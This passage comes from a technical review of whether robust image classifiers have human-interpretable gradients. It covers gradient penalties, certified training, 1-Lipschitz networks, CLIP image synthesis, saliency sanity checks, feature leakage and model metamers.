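Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, adding the penalty λ‖∇ₓL‖² to the loss. The gradients looked smoother and easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks, though Ross and Doshi-Velez make no quantitative claim about this. They also altered images to make the networks predict chosen digits, then asked 11 people to name the two most plausible labels for each altered image. On MNIST, people thought the target digit was the best label for 16.4% of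 the images made with the penalized network and 2.0% of those made with an ordinary one. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%.

The study is small. People judged the penalized network's mistakes unreasonable less often than the ordinary network's, but the p-values for this difference were 0.07 and 0.08. Still, it used human judges, while most later studies relied on the authors' own impressions. It also tested whether following the gradient produces the target class, which is how Ganz and colleagues test alignment, so a difference in measures can't explain the disagreement. Srinivas and Fleuret also generated images by following gradients, and their network with a gradient-size penalty did best.

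The strength of the penalty is a more likely explanation for conflicting results. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients were unaligned when the penalty was too weak or too strong. Similarly, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the gradients of their network trained on images of house numbers became easier to interpret at the penalty strengths that also improved accuracy under a single-step attack.

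Training can also fail before the penalty is strong enough to be useful. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw the penalty fail on a ReLU network, the network ended with only 16.9% clean accuracy, compared with about 60% with smooth units. They also needed a low initial learning rate and an optimizer that adapts its step sizes. Srinivas and colleagues also lowered the learning rate when they used large penalties. Someone who tried the penalty without these precautions could easily conclude that it gives neither robustness nor alignment.

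Ganz and colleagues' statement is therefore wrong about Ross and Doshi-Velez, and well-trained networks with a suitable penalty do have aligned gradients. The early networks were also less robust than they might seem. They resisted adversarial examples computed on other networks but, as Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge, seemed vulnerable to direct attacks.

### Certified training with interval bounds

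Interval bound propagation trains networks to be provably robust. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how the method starts from the box of all images within L∞ distance ε of an image x₀ and computes a box that contains every possible output of each layer. For a linear layer with weights W, the new box has centre Wx₀ and half-widths |W| times ε, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The last layer's box gives a lower bound on the gap between the correct logit and each other logit. If all these bounds are positive, no attack within the original box can succeed.

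For a single linear layer with weights w, the lower bound is

w·x₀ − ε Σ|wᵢ|

Training to raise the bound penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, as L∞ adversarial training does, so it should remove static from the gradient. With several layers, however, the boxes can be much too large. Suppose one layer copies a pixel into two units and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the computed interval runs from −2ε to 2ε. Training on such bounds penalizes sensitivity that the network does not have and could push the network into the regime of excessive robustness.

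*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reports a network with 80.09% clean accuracy and 63.78% verified accuracy at one of the L∞ radii it tested. Because this robustness is guaranteed, the network would be a strong counterexample if its gradients were meaningless to people. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well the gradients of such networks align with human perception.

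### 1-Lipschitz networks

Another kind of network has its guarantee built in. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the L2 distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖

If f is 1-Lipschitz and its sign gives the class, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)| can change the class. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, built such classifiers by constraining every layer. Their loss comes from optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving its points as short a distance as possible on average. The loss rewards a large difference between the average scores of the two classes and penalizes images that score below a set margin.

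The Lipschitz constraint alone does not produce alignment. In the earlier linear model, the classifier with weights (u + 3v)/√10 satisfies it, although the cosine with the meaningful direction u is only 0.316. The transport loss makes the difference. If the classes lie at mu and −mu and the weights w have length 1, the difference between the average scores is

2m (w·u)

which is 2m times the cosine. Maximizing it turns the gradient toward u and also moves the decision boundary as far from the data as possible. Cross-entropy also rewards larger scores, so it should have a similar effect until the loss becomes negligible.

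Serrurier and colleagues prove a more general version for a network that minimizes their loss perfectly. Optimal transport pairs each image with a partner from the other class, and the network's gradient lies along the line between them. If the classes are far enough apart, the nearest adversarial example lies on the same line, so the best attack moves the image toward its partner. But the pairing, like the nearest-neighbour target of Ganz and colleagues, depends on the pixel distance between images. A photograph of an animal may therefore be paired with an image that matches its background better than the animal's pose.

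Following the gradient changed pictures of clothing and faces in understandable ways, such as opening a closed mouth. The changes were less clear on ImageNet, which Serrurier and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of transport between 1,000 classes. Yet on ImageNet their gradient maps matched the image regions people consider important better than the maps from more than 100 other networks did, including one trained to match human attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents this as a way to get human-aligned networks without collecting data on human attention. Because the comparison uses the gradient's absolute value, it tests whether the network is sensitive to the right places but not whether following the gradient would change them in the right way.

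The ImageNet networks reached 67% and 70% accuracy, compared with 75% for an ordinary one, but their guarantee may be weak. The training margin was only 0.05, a tenth of the usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10 even if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Scores can exceed the margin, but the loss barely penalizes scores that only just reach it. These networks therefore aren't a clear example of high robustness with poor class-changing gradients.

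*How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) tested 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 without the transport loss and found that explanations of their predictions were more consistent and generalized better. These properties differ from perceptual alignment, since explanations could consistently highlight the same pattern even if it were meaningless to people.

### Purifiers, generative classifiers and the choice of norm

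Some defences remove perturbations from an image before classifying it. In these systems, the result depends on which gradient one displays. Suppose that a purifier projects each input onto the line along u before the linear classifier u + 3v sees it. The output of the whole system is

(u + 3v)·u (u·x) = u·x

so its gradient is exactly u, and it is as robust as the perfectly aligned classifier. The gradient of the classifier alone is still u + 3v. Someone who displayed only that gradient would find a robust system with a meaningless picture, but the static in the picture has no effect on the system's answers.

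Generative classifiers estimate how probable an image is under each class and choose the class with the highest value. As with joint energy-based models, a good density model should give them meaningful gradients whether or not they are robust, so they are more likely to have meaningful gradients without robustness than the reverse.

Adversarial training has produced aligned gradients with both the L2 norm, in the image synthesis of Santurkar and colleagues, and the L∞ norm, in the experiments of Aggarwal and colleagues. The choice of norm might still affect how the gradients look, because L∞ training favours near-zero values, which could break an object into isolated pixels. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradients of their L∞-trained transformer had more near-zero values than those of the one trained with the size penalty, almost entirely in the green colour channel, but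 the two followed the image's edges equally well.

### The nearest thing to a clean separation

The most accurate and robust candidates come from an experiment in which Salvatore and colleagues generated images from random noise. They show results for three L∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks. The network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognizable image for any of the ten classes. The one with 60% produced a recognizable dog and horse, and the one with 71% produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer. This last network classifies at least 71% of ordinary photographs correctly, but its images for the other seven classes were unrecognizable.

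The starting point explains the failures of the most robust networks better than stopping at 90% confidence does. Their images started from random noise, which is unlike anything in the training data, and robust accuracy describes a network's behaviour only close to photographs. Stopping at 90% confidence does not seem to be the cause, because the images had moved a distance of about 24 from the noise, around five times the radius at which Tsipras and colleagues had obtained recognizable CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 8/255 had a similar robust accuracy to the weakest of these three, and it did turn photographs of one class into another. The networks of Salvatore and colleagues would probably do the same, in which case they would be robust networks that fail a test of alignment starting from noise but pass one starting from photographs.

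A robust classifier need not have readable gradients at individual images. Adding 0.01 sin(ω v·x) to one logit of an accurate, robust network with aligned gradients gives it the same kind of ripple as the earlier function h. The new term can change an answer only where the two highest logits are within 0.01 of each other, so accuracy and robust accuracy stay almost the same. But its slope can reach 0.01ω, so a large enough ω makes the original gradient unreadable at almost every image. Image synthesis with small enough steps can still work.

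Among networks not altered in this way, the STL networks, the small transformers and the excessively regularized networks all lose too much accuracy to be convincing counterexamples. The networks of Salvatore and colleagues are accurate and robust, but they count as lacking alignment only if one accepts random noise as a fair starting point.

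## How the way of producing the picture affects what it shows

Starting from random noise instead of a photograph can make a robust network look unaligned. Changing the procedure can also produce recognizable images from models that are easy to fool.

### Recognizable images from ordinary CLIP models

A CLIP model has two networks. One turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. The cosine between the two lists measures how well the image and caption match. Small pixel changes can fool these models, but Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used them to generate coherent images without further training. They altered an image until it matched a prompt such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

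When the search adjusts the pixels directly, the fit becomes almost perfect but the image looks like noise. Fort and Whitaker instead wrote the image as a sum of components, from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Here Pᵣ is a component with r pixels on each side, and resize enlarges it to 224 by 224. The tanh function keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components at once over 100 steps. At each step, it makes 32 copies of the current image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in both directions, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It then combines the gradients from three CLIP models, although one model is enough.

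Fort and Whitaker compare three images to show the effect of each part of their method. Optimizing the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models gave some structure but no coherent object, and also adding the components gave a natural-looking picture. They report that neither the components nor the shifts and noise are sufficient alone, but their comparison includes no scores and no image made with the components alone.

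Fort and Whitaker's procedure generates images with CLIP without changing its weights, so CLIP remains as easy to fool as before. This makes CLIP a counterexample to their suggestion that the ability to generate images might serve as a proxy for robustness.

### What the sum of components contributes

Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to match or classify images contain rich knowledge of how to generate them, and that optimizing pixels directly fails to bring this knowledge out. Alternatively, the procedure itself may make the images look natural.

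A rough calculation supports the second reading for at least one property. Let g be the gradient with respect to the pixels and Uᵣ the operation that enlarges Pᵣ. While tanh is nearly linear, a gradient step on all the components changes the image in proportion to

Σᵣ UᵣUᵣᵀ g

The 1×1 component, for example, adds up the gradient over all 50,176 pixel positions and then changes every pixel by that total. In general, component r multiplies any pattern coarse enough for it to represent by about (224/r)². A pattern that repeats f times across the image needs r to be at least about 2f. With one component of every size, the total multiplier is roughly

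224² / (2f) − 224

The multiplier is about 12,000 for a pattern that repeats twice across the image and about 1,000 for one that repeats twenty times. Over most of the range, it is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency, so the power, its square, is roughly proportional to 1/f². Natural photographs have the same 1/f² spectrum. Fort and Whitaker found this spectrum in their images and took it as evidence that the method guides the search toward natural images. But the result would have about the same spectrum if g were pure static, with equal power at every frequency.

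Static with a 1/f² spectrum looks like clouds, not like a volcano or the flag of Brazil. The procedure uses no photographs, and the prompt affects the image only through CLIP, so the content named in the prompt must come from the model. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models gave especially poor images for no obvious reason, which would be hard to explain if the procedure alone determined the result.

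The earlier linear classifier with weights u + 3v shows how both readings can be true. Suppose u is a coarse pattern, v is fine static, and the procedure multiplies steps along u by 10 and leaves steps along v unchanged. The image then moves along 10u + 3v, whose cosine with u is 0.96, compared with 0.316 for the plain gradient. The classifier already gave some weight to the meaningful direction u, and if that weight had been zero, no multiplier could have produced movement along u. But the procedure does not move the decision boundary, so a data point at 10u is still only 3.16 away from it, and an attacker can still use the static.

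The wording of the prompts also affected the pictures. For many images, Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, because the requested content otherwise tends to appear in the image as written text. They discouraged overlapping images in the same way. These additions improve the illustrations but hide that written words raise CLIP's score.

### The same models under other procedures

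*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of generating images with CLIP on 10,000 captions. In the table, a lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and a higher Inception Score indicate better images. Caption match is CLIP's score for how well the image fits the caption.

| Procedure | CLIP model | FID | Inception Score | Caption match |
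|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel optimization with random alterations | Ordinary | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one model | Ordinary | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three models | Ordinary | 121.6 | 8.4 | 36.9 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues | Ordinary | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |
| CLIPAG | Adversarially fine-tuned | 42.3 | 18.7 | 34.7 |

The first procedure comes from *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024). It starts from random noise. At every step it randomly changes the picture's geometry and colour and adds noise, on the reasoning that an altered picture of a bird should still match "bird". It has by far the best caption match but the lowest Inception Score, so a close fit to the caption does not guarantee a natural image. It beats Direct Ascent Synthesis with one model on FID, which suggests that the contrast in Fort and Whitaker's three pictures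 depends partly on how basic their pixel optimization was.

D'Orazio and colleagues represent the image with a small network that maps each position to a colour, and they adjust coarse features before fine ones. Their search starts from a blurred copy of a real picture whose caption resembles the prompt, and it also pulls the result toward similar real pictures. Part of the improvement in FID may therefore come from those pictures rather than from CLIP. Procedure matters a great deal, but in this comparison CLIPAG, which adversarially fine-tunes CLIP itself, still did better on both measures of image quality than all the procedures for ordinary CLIP models.

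Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They took the model's internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and searched for an image with a similar representation at that layer. They asked another model, GPT-5, what each image showed. For images made using the first layer, when the question named the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons, compared with 25% of the seasons by guessing. Without the category, it reliably recognized only animals.

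At layers 15 and 20 the method failed for almost every category, possibly because of its objective. In Gemma's middle layers, the words "apple" and "orange" had a higher cosine similarity to white noise than to photographs of either fruit, so maximizing similarity would not necessarily produce a natural image. In a second model, InternVL 3, there was no such failure for animals. Wybitul and colleagues stress that a recognizable image is evidence that the model connects a word with the appearance of what it names, but a failed search does not prove that the model lacks this connection. They also say that people would struggle to identify many of the images GPT-5 recognized, so GPT-5's verdicts cannot stand in for human perception.

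### Logit gradients and the softmax

The choice of model output to differentiate can matter as much as the search. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding the same differentiable function of the image, g(x), to every logit, so that z̃ₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + g(x). The new probabilities are

p̃ₖ = exp(zₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zₖ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pₖ

Every prediction, every confidence and the loss stay exactly the same at every image. But the gradient of each logit becomes

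∇z̃ₖ = ∇zₖ + ∇g

Adding the same arbitrary function g to every logit can make a logit's gradient look like anything, but it doesn't change the loss gradient. For the correct class k, the loss gradient is −∇zₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ, so adding g contributes −∇g + Σⱼ pⱼ∇g, which is zero because the probabilities pⱼ add up to one.

If a classifier has the logits ½(u + 3v)·x for "dog" and −½(u + 3v)·x for "cat", adding 10u·x to both raises the cosine between the dog gradient and u from 0.316 to 0.99 without moving the decision boundary. The manipulation is detectable from the cat gradient, which now also points toward "dog", with a cosine of 0.99 to u. Subtracting the cat gradient from the dog gradient cancels the added term and gives u + 3v, as before.

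*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. Altering the network in this way strongly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities.

Studies of perceptually aligned gradients differ in which output they use. Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients of the loss, and Santurkar and colleagues generated images by lowering the loss, so adding the same function to every logit would not have changed their pictures. It would not change the bound of Etmann and colleagues either, because that bound uses the difference between two logits. Kaur and colleagues, Noack and colleagues, and Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju mostly relied on logit gradients, which such a function could change. Ganz and colleagues also used logit gradients, but trained them toward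 a different target for each class, which constrains the differences between logits as well.

Ordinary training doesn't determine the function shared by all the logits, so this function can affect the picture even if nobody has tampered with the network. It may be why Kaur and colleagues got better pictures from a logit than from a probability, and why Zhu and colleagues got better pictures from a logit than from the full loss. Kaur and colleagues' result may also have occurred because a probability close to zero is nearly flat, which makes it hard to raise by following its gradient.

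The same problem affects a common test of saliency maps, which deletes the pixels a map marks as unimportant and measures how much the output changes. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that some versions measure the change in a logit and recommend using the probabilities or the accuracy instead. Using the loss does not fully protect gradient pictures either, because a fine ripple like the one in the earlier function h can also spoil the loss gradient.

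### Saliency maps that survive random weights

Some methods process the gradient before displaying it, and the picture can come from that processing rather than from the gradient. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an ImageNet network with random values in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each stage. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change as the weights are replaced.

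The plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark important regions. But Guided Backpropagation gave the same picture throughout. It sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU unit, so its result is no longer the derivative of the network's output. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, also failed.

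Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the photograph and the blank image. The outline of a bird was still visible in these maps after several stages of randomization, although the correlation between the old and new values fell to zero almost immediately when their signs were taken into account. The outline comes from the multiplication. For example, an MNIST digit has a background of zeros, so multiplying it by any gradient, even a random one, gives zero everywhere except on the digit.

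Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed greatly from those of a normally trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image.

These failures therefore don't count against the plain gradients used in most studies of perceptual alignment. Passing a sanity check shows only that a picture depends on the weights and labels, not that it is meaningful; an ordinary network's gradient passes but looks like static. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the backward pass unmodified produce different pictures when the weights are randomized, and suggests that randomization may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier.

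The results of these tests also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects and trained one network to name a digit and another to name a shape. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, so this test gave no reason to prefer either method.

Even a plain gradient can owe some of its appearance to the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3×3 filter, passes the results through ReLU units and adds up their outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform region the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the gradient traces edges even if the filter is random. This is a reason for caution about measures that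 compare gradients with edges, such as that of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, although their standard transformer shows that larger networks don't necessarily trace edges.

### Regularizers and shared invariances

Another way to study a network is to look for different images that it represents identically and check whether they also look alike to people. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) introduced the basic method, which reconstructs an image from its representation, and chose the strength of the regularizer for each layer partly by looking at the results. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, measured how much the choice of regularizer matters. They started from noise and minimized

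‖h(x) − h(t)‖ / ‖h(t)‖ + λR(x)

where t is the target photograph, h is the network's representation in its second-to-last layer, and R is the regularizer. They tried three options. The first was no regularizer. The second, "human-leaning" option required the representation to match even after random changes of colour, scale and rotation. The third was an adversarial regularizer that rewarded images for looking different from the target according to LPIPS.

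A reconstruction counted as aligned if it was closer to the target than to the starting noise, as measured by LPIPS. The table gives the percentage of aligned reconstructions for some of the CIFAR-10 networks. The adversarial training used an L2 radius of 1.

| Network | Robust accuracy | No regularizer | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
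| DenseNet-121, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 48.4 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 50.9 | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-121, adversarially trained | 52.9 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 1.3 |

The human-leaning regularizer made even standard networks appear to share some human invariances, while the adversarial one made every network appear to share almost none. Both results can be true because a network can represent a natural-looking image and a strange one the same way it represents the target. Like the human-leaning regularizer, Direct Ascent Synthesis restricts the search to images people can interpret.

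Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regularizer. The search still has a starting point and a step rule, but these are the same for every network, so differences between the results must come from the networks. By this measure, VGG16 is an exception to the usual pattern. Its robust accuracy was within five points of DenseNet-121's, yet almost none of its reconstructions counted as aligned. This does not show that VGG16's class gradients are meaningless, because reconstructing a whole representation is a different task from following the gradient of one class.

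LPIPS also rated VGG16 lower than people did. Human judges matched 38.8% of VGG16's reconstructions made without a regularizer to the target, while LPIPS matched 4.0%. For the robust ResNet-18, the figures were 96.0% and 87.3%. Human judges and LPIPS ranked the CIFAR-10 robust networks in the same order, but LPIPS scored the weakest of them much too low.

The near-zero scores under the adversarial regularizer should be read with more caution. LPIPS, itself a neural network, was used both to guide the search and to score the results, so some images may have scored near zero because of errors in LPIPS, without looking very different from their targets to a person. The human surveys didn't cover these images. But the examples that Nanda and colleagues print look nothing like their targets, even for an adversarially trained ImageNet network, so at least some of the mismatches are real.

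## Whether a meaningful-looking gradient shows learned semantics

A recognizable gradient shows that a network has learned what a class means only if three premises hold. The first is that people recognize the class in the gradient, or in an image made by following it. The second is that the gradient shows what the network's output depends on. The third is that the output depends on the features that make an image a member of the class. If all three hold for "dog", the network identifies dogs by the features that make them dogs, and it is fair to say that it has learned what the class means.

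Earlier cases challenge different premises. Direct Ascent Synthesis challenges the premise about recognition, since people recognize its objects partly because its procedure favours coarse patterns. Two cases challenge the premise that the gradient shows what the output depends on. Adding the same function to every logit changes the logit gradients without changing any answer, and networks with aligned gradients but little robustness have answers that also depend on noise the pictures don't show. Template targets challenge the premise about class membership, because following a gradient for "truck" may only blend in parts of one photograph of a truck.

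A meaningless-looking gradient doesn't reliably show that a model has failed to learn semantics, either. The day-and-night classifier's gradient looks blank, but it reflects brightness, which is arguably the right feature for its task.

### Whether large gradients mark informative pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested an assumption behind many saliency maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Then they made two new versions of the dataset, one that kept only the top k percent of pixels in each image and one that kept only the bottom k percent, with all other pixels set to zero. They trained a new network of the same design on each version and took the difference:

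DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. If a new network reached 60% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 70% with the bottom tenth, the score would be −10 points, and the pixels with larger gradients would be less informative. The test uses retraining because the original network was never trained on images full of black gaps and might fail on them for that reason alone.

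For normally trained networks, the result depended on the dataset. Small fully connected networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing they did no better than a random ranking at most values of k. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever k was below 40%. Adversarially trained networks scored much better on all four datasets, and stronger training raised their scores further. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with gradients of the loss, so a function shared by all the logits can't explain it. So a normally trained network's gradient can depend on the trained weights, as Adebayo and colleagues found, and still be largest at the less informative pixels.

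The score is an imperfect measure of what the original network used. It measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, but the original network may have relied on other pixels. The pattern of gaps also depends on the original network's prediction, so a new network might infer the class from the gaps. Robust networks' gradients also tend to follow edges, which are informative in almost any photograph, so a plain edge detector might get a positive score without any information about the classes.

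To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative pixels are known in advance. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square crossed by diagonals. Both standard and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted the square's block as well as the digit, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

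This shows that the robust networks' gradients don't simply follow edges, because the square has edges too. But the square never varies, so BlockMNIST has the same weakness as Srinivas and colleagues' test with the letter "A". Neither test can show whether a robust network ignores irrelevant variation in the data or ignores only changes that never occur there.

### Leakage between images

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' gradients highlighted the square because other images have a digit in that position, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. These networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

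They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. In one version, an image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are zero. The simplest accurate classifier adds up the first five numbers:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, although only one position in each image holds any information. A linear classifier can't do better, because its gradient is the same for every image. A network with a hidden layer could, but Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide one can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients at all five positions. In their experiments, standard networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way.

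Networks trained against L∞ attacks of size 0.35 had large gradients only at the position that held the signal. The reason is easy to see here. An attacker can shift each of the five numbers by 0.35, which lowers the simple sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and changes the answer. A robust classifier can instead ignore values smaller than the attack:

f(x) = Σⱼ [max(0, xⱼ − 0.35) − max(0, −xⱼ − 0.35)], for j from 1 to 5

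The attacker now gains nothing by changing the four empty positions and can lower the output only from 0.65 to 0.30. Small changes at an empty position have no effect, so the gradient there is zero. On these data, the threshold that provides robustness also removes the leakage. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training removes leakage in deep networks.

Leakage explains scores near zero better than it explains the ResNets' negative scores. If the gradient is equally large wherever a feature could appear, the ranking should be uninformative, not misleading. Saturation could explain the negative scores. Suppose the signal can be in any of the ten positions and the classifier sums tanh(3xⱼ) over them. The function levels off at the position that holds the signal, so the slope there is only about a hundredth of the slope at an empty position. The largest gradients would then all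 be at positions with no information about the label.

A leaked gradient is still a correct derivative. The gradient is large at the square because adding a digit there would change the network's answer. People usually read a saliency map as showing what produced the answer rather than what would change it, and for standard networks that reading is often wrong. It is safer for robust networks, at least for locating the evidence. DiffROAR doesn't test whether following the gradient changes those pixels in a meaningful way.

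### Robust networks that rely on backgrounds

Even if a robust network's gradient correctly shows what the network relies on, the network may still rely on the wrong thing. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on backgrounds.

They begin with linear regression on two kinds of features. Core features determine the correct output, while spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones. For Gaussian data, the average squared error under the worst attack of size ε is

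c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where θ stands for the weights, σ² is the ordinary squared error, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The way to measure the weights depends on the attack. For L2 attacks, ‖θ‖ is their usual length, and for L∞ attacks it is the sum of their absolute values.

A small example shows why this can favour spurious features. Suppose a core feature and a background feature always have the same value. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature gives a weight vector of length 1. Putting a weight of one half on each feature gives the same outputs but a length of only 0.71, so L2 training favours using both, and an attacker then has to spread the perturbation over two features. The absolute weights sum to 1 either way, so L∞ training favours neither option. But if the background feature is always three times as large as the core feature, a weight of one third on the background alone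 gives the same outputs with a smaller sum, and L∞ training will use only the background.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, using two network sizes, two norms and five attack strengths. One test used ImageNet-9, which places objects from nine broad classes on backgrounds taken from either other images of the same class or random classes. The accuracy gap between the two versions measures how much a network depends on the background. The gap was larger than in standard networks for nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L∞-trained ones. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.7% of its original value for a standard ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for the one trained against L2 attacks of size 5.

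The Waterbirds dataset gave a similar result. The task is to tell land birds from waterbirds, and 95% of the training images show a bird on the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the standard networks did. Because the earlier layers stayed fixed, this shows that robust features make it easier to rely on the background, but does not show that the original ImageNet classifiers did so.

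Another comparison helps separate background reliance from a general loss of accuracy. On ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, the robust networks lost accuracy in proportion to their lower accuracy on clean images. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in people's homes, they lost more than that proportion. ObjectNet also varies the objects' viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not account for all the extra loss.

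A spurious cue can even make a network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images from five of the classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a slight green one. The stronger the correlation between tint and class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images.

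Moayeri and colleagues don't display their networks' gradients, but Santurkar and colleagues got recognizable ImageNet objects from the same kind of L2 training. If following the gradient for "waterbird" added a beak and a lake, most viewers would accept both as fitting the class. The lake is a meaningful feature, but it doesn't define the class, since a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. Whether people recognize the result is therefore a poor test of whether the network uses the right feature, unless the wrong feature looks out of place, as the blue sky did when Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn zebras into horses.

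The split between signal and distractor doesn't solve this problem, because water that helps predict the label counts as signal. Testing whether a network relies on the bird or the background requires images in which the two are associated with different labels.

### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) compared networks with human vision without using a class gradient. They used model metamers, images that differ from a photograph but produce nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. Like Nanda and colleagues, they started from noise and matched a photograph's activations, but they did so at several stages of each network. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. If a network is insensitive only to differences that people also ignore,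 people should recognize its metamers.

This complements a test of robustness, because a network could pass either test and fail the other. An adversarial attack searches for changes that affect the network but not people, while a metamer shows the opposite kind of change.

People could barely recognize the late-stage metamers of the ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. Metamers of adversarially trained networks were significantly more recognizable, though still much less so than photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size as the attacks did not make metamers more recognizable. This is compatible with the aligned gradients that Srinivas and colleagues got from noise training, because such training typically uses much larger noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 194 on a 224-by-224 colour image, while attacks in adversarial training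 on ImageNet often have a norm of about 3.

The search procedure also affected how many metamers people recognized. When Feather and colleagues added a term to the search that rewards smooth images, people recognized more of a standard network's metamers, but still fewer than they did for an adversarially trained network. Smoothness alone therefore can't explain the benefit of adversarial training.

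A network's robustness poorly predicted how recognizable its metamers were. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two variants of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filters out fine detail before each step that reduces the image's resolution, and the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The first had much more recognizable metamers.

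People were also better at recognizing a network's metamers when other networks classified them correctly. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some things for reasons peculiar to that network, besides what the task allows it to ignore. This counts against the idea that even the robust networks have learned just what defines a class, because networks that had done so should ignore much the same things.

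### Measuring what people notice

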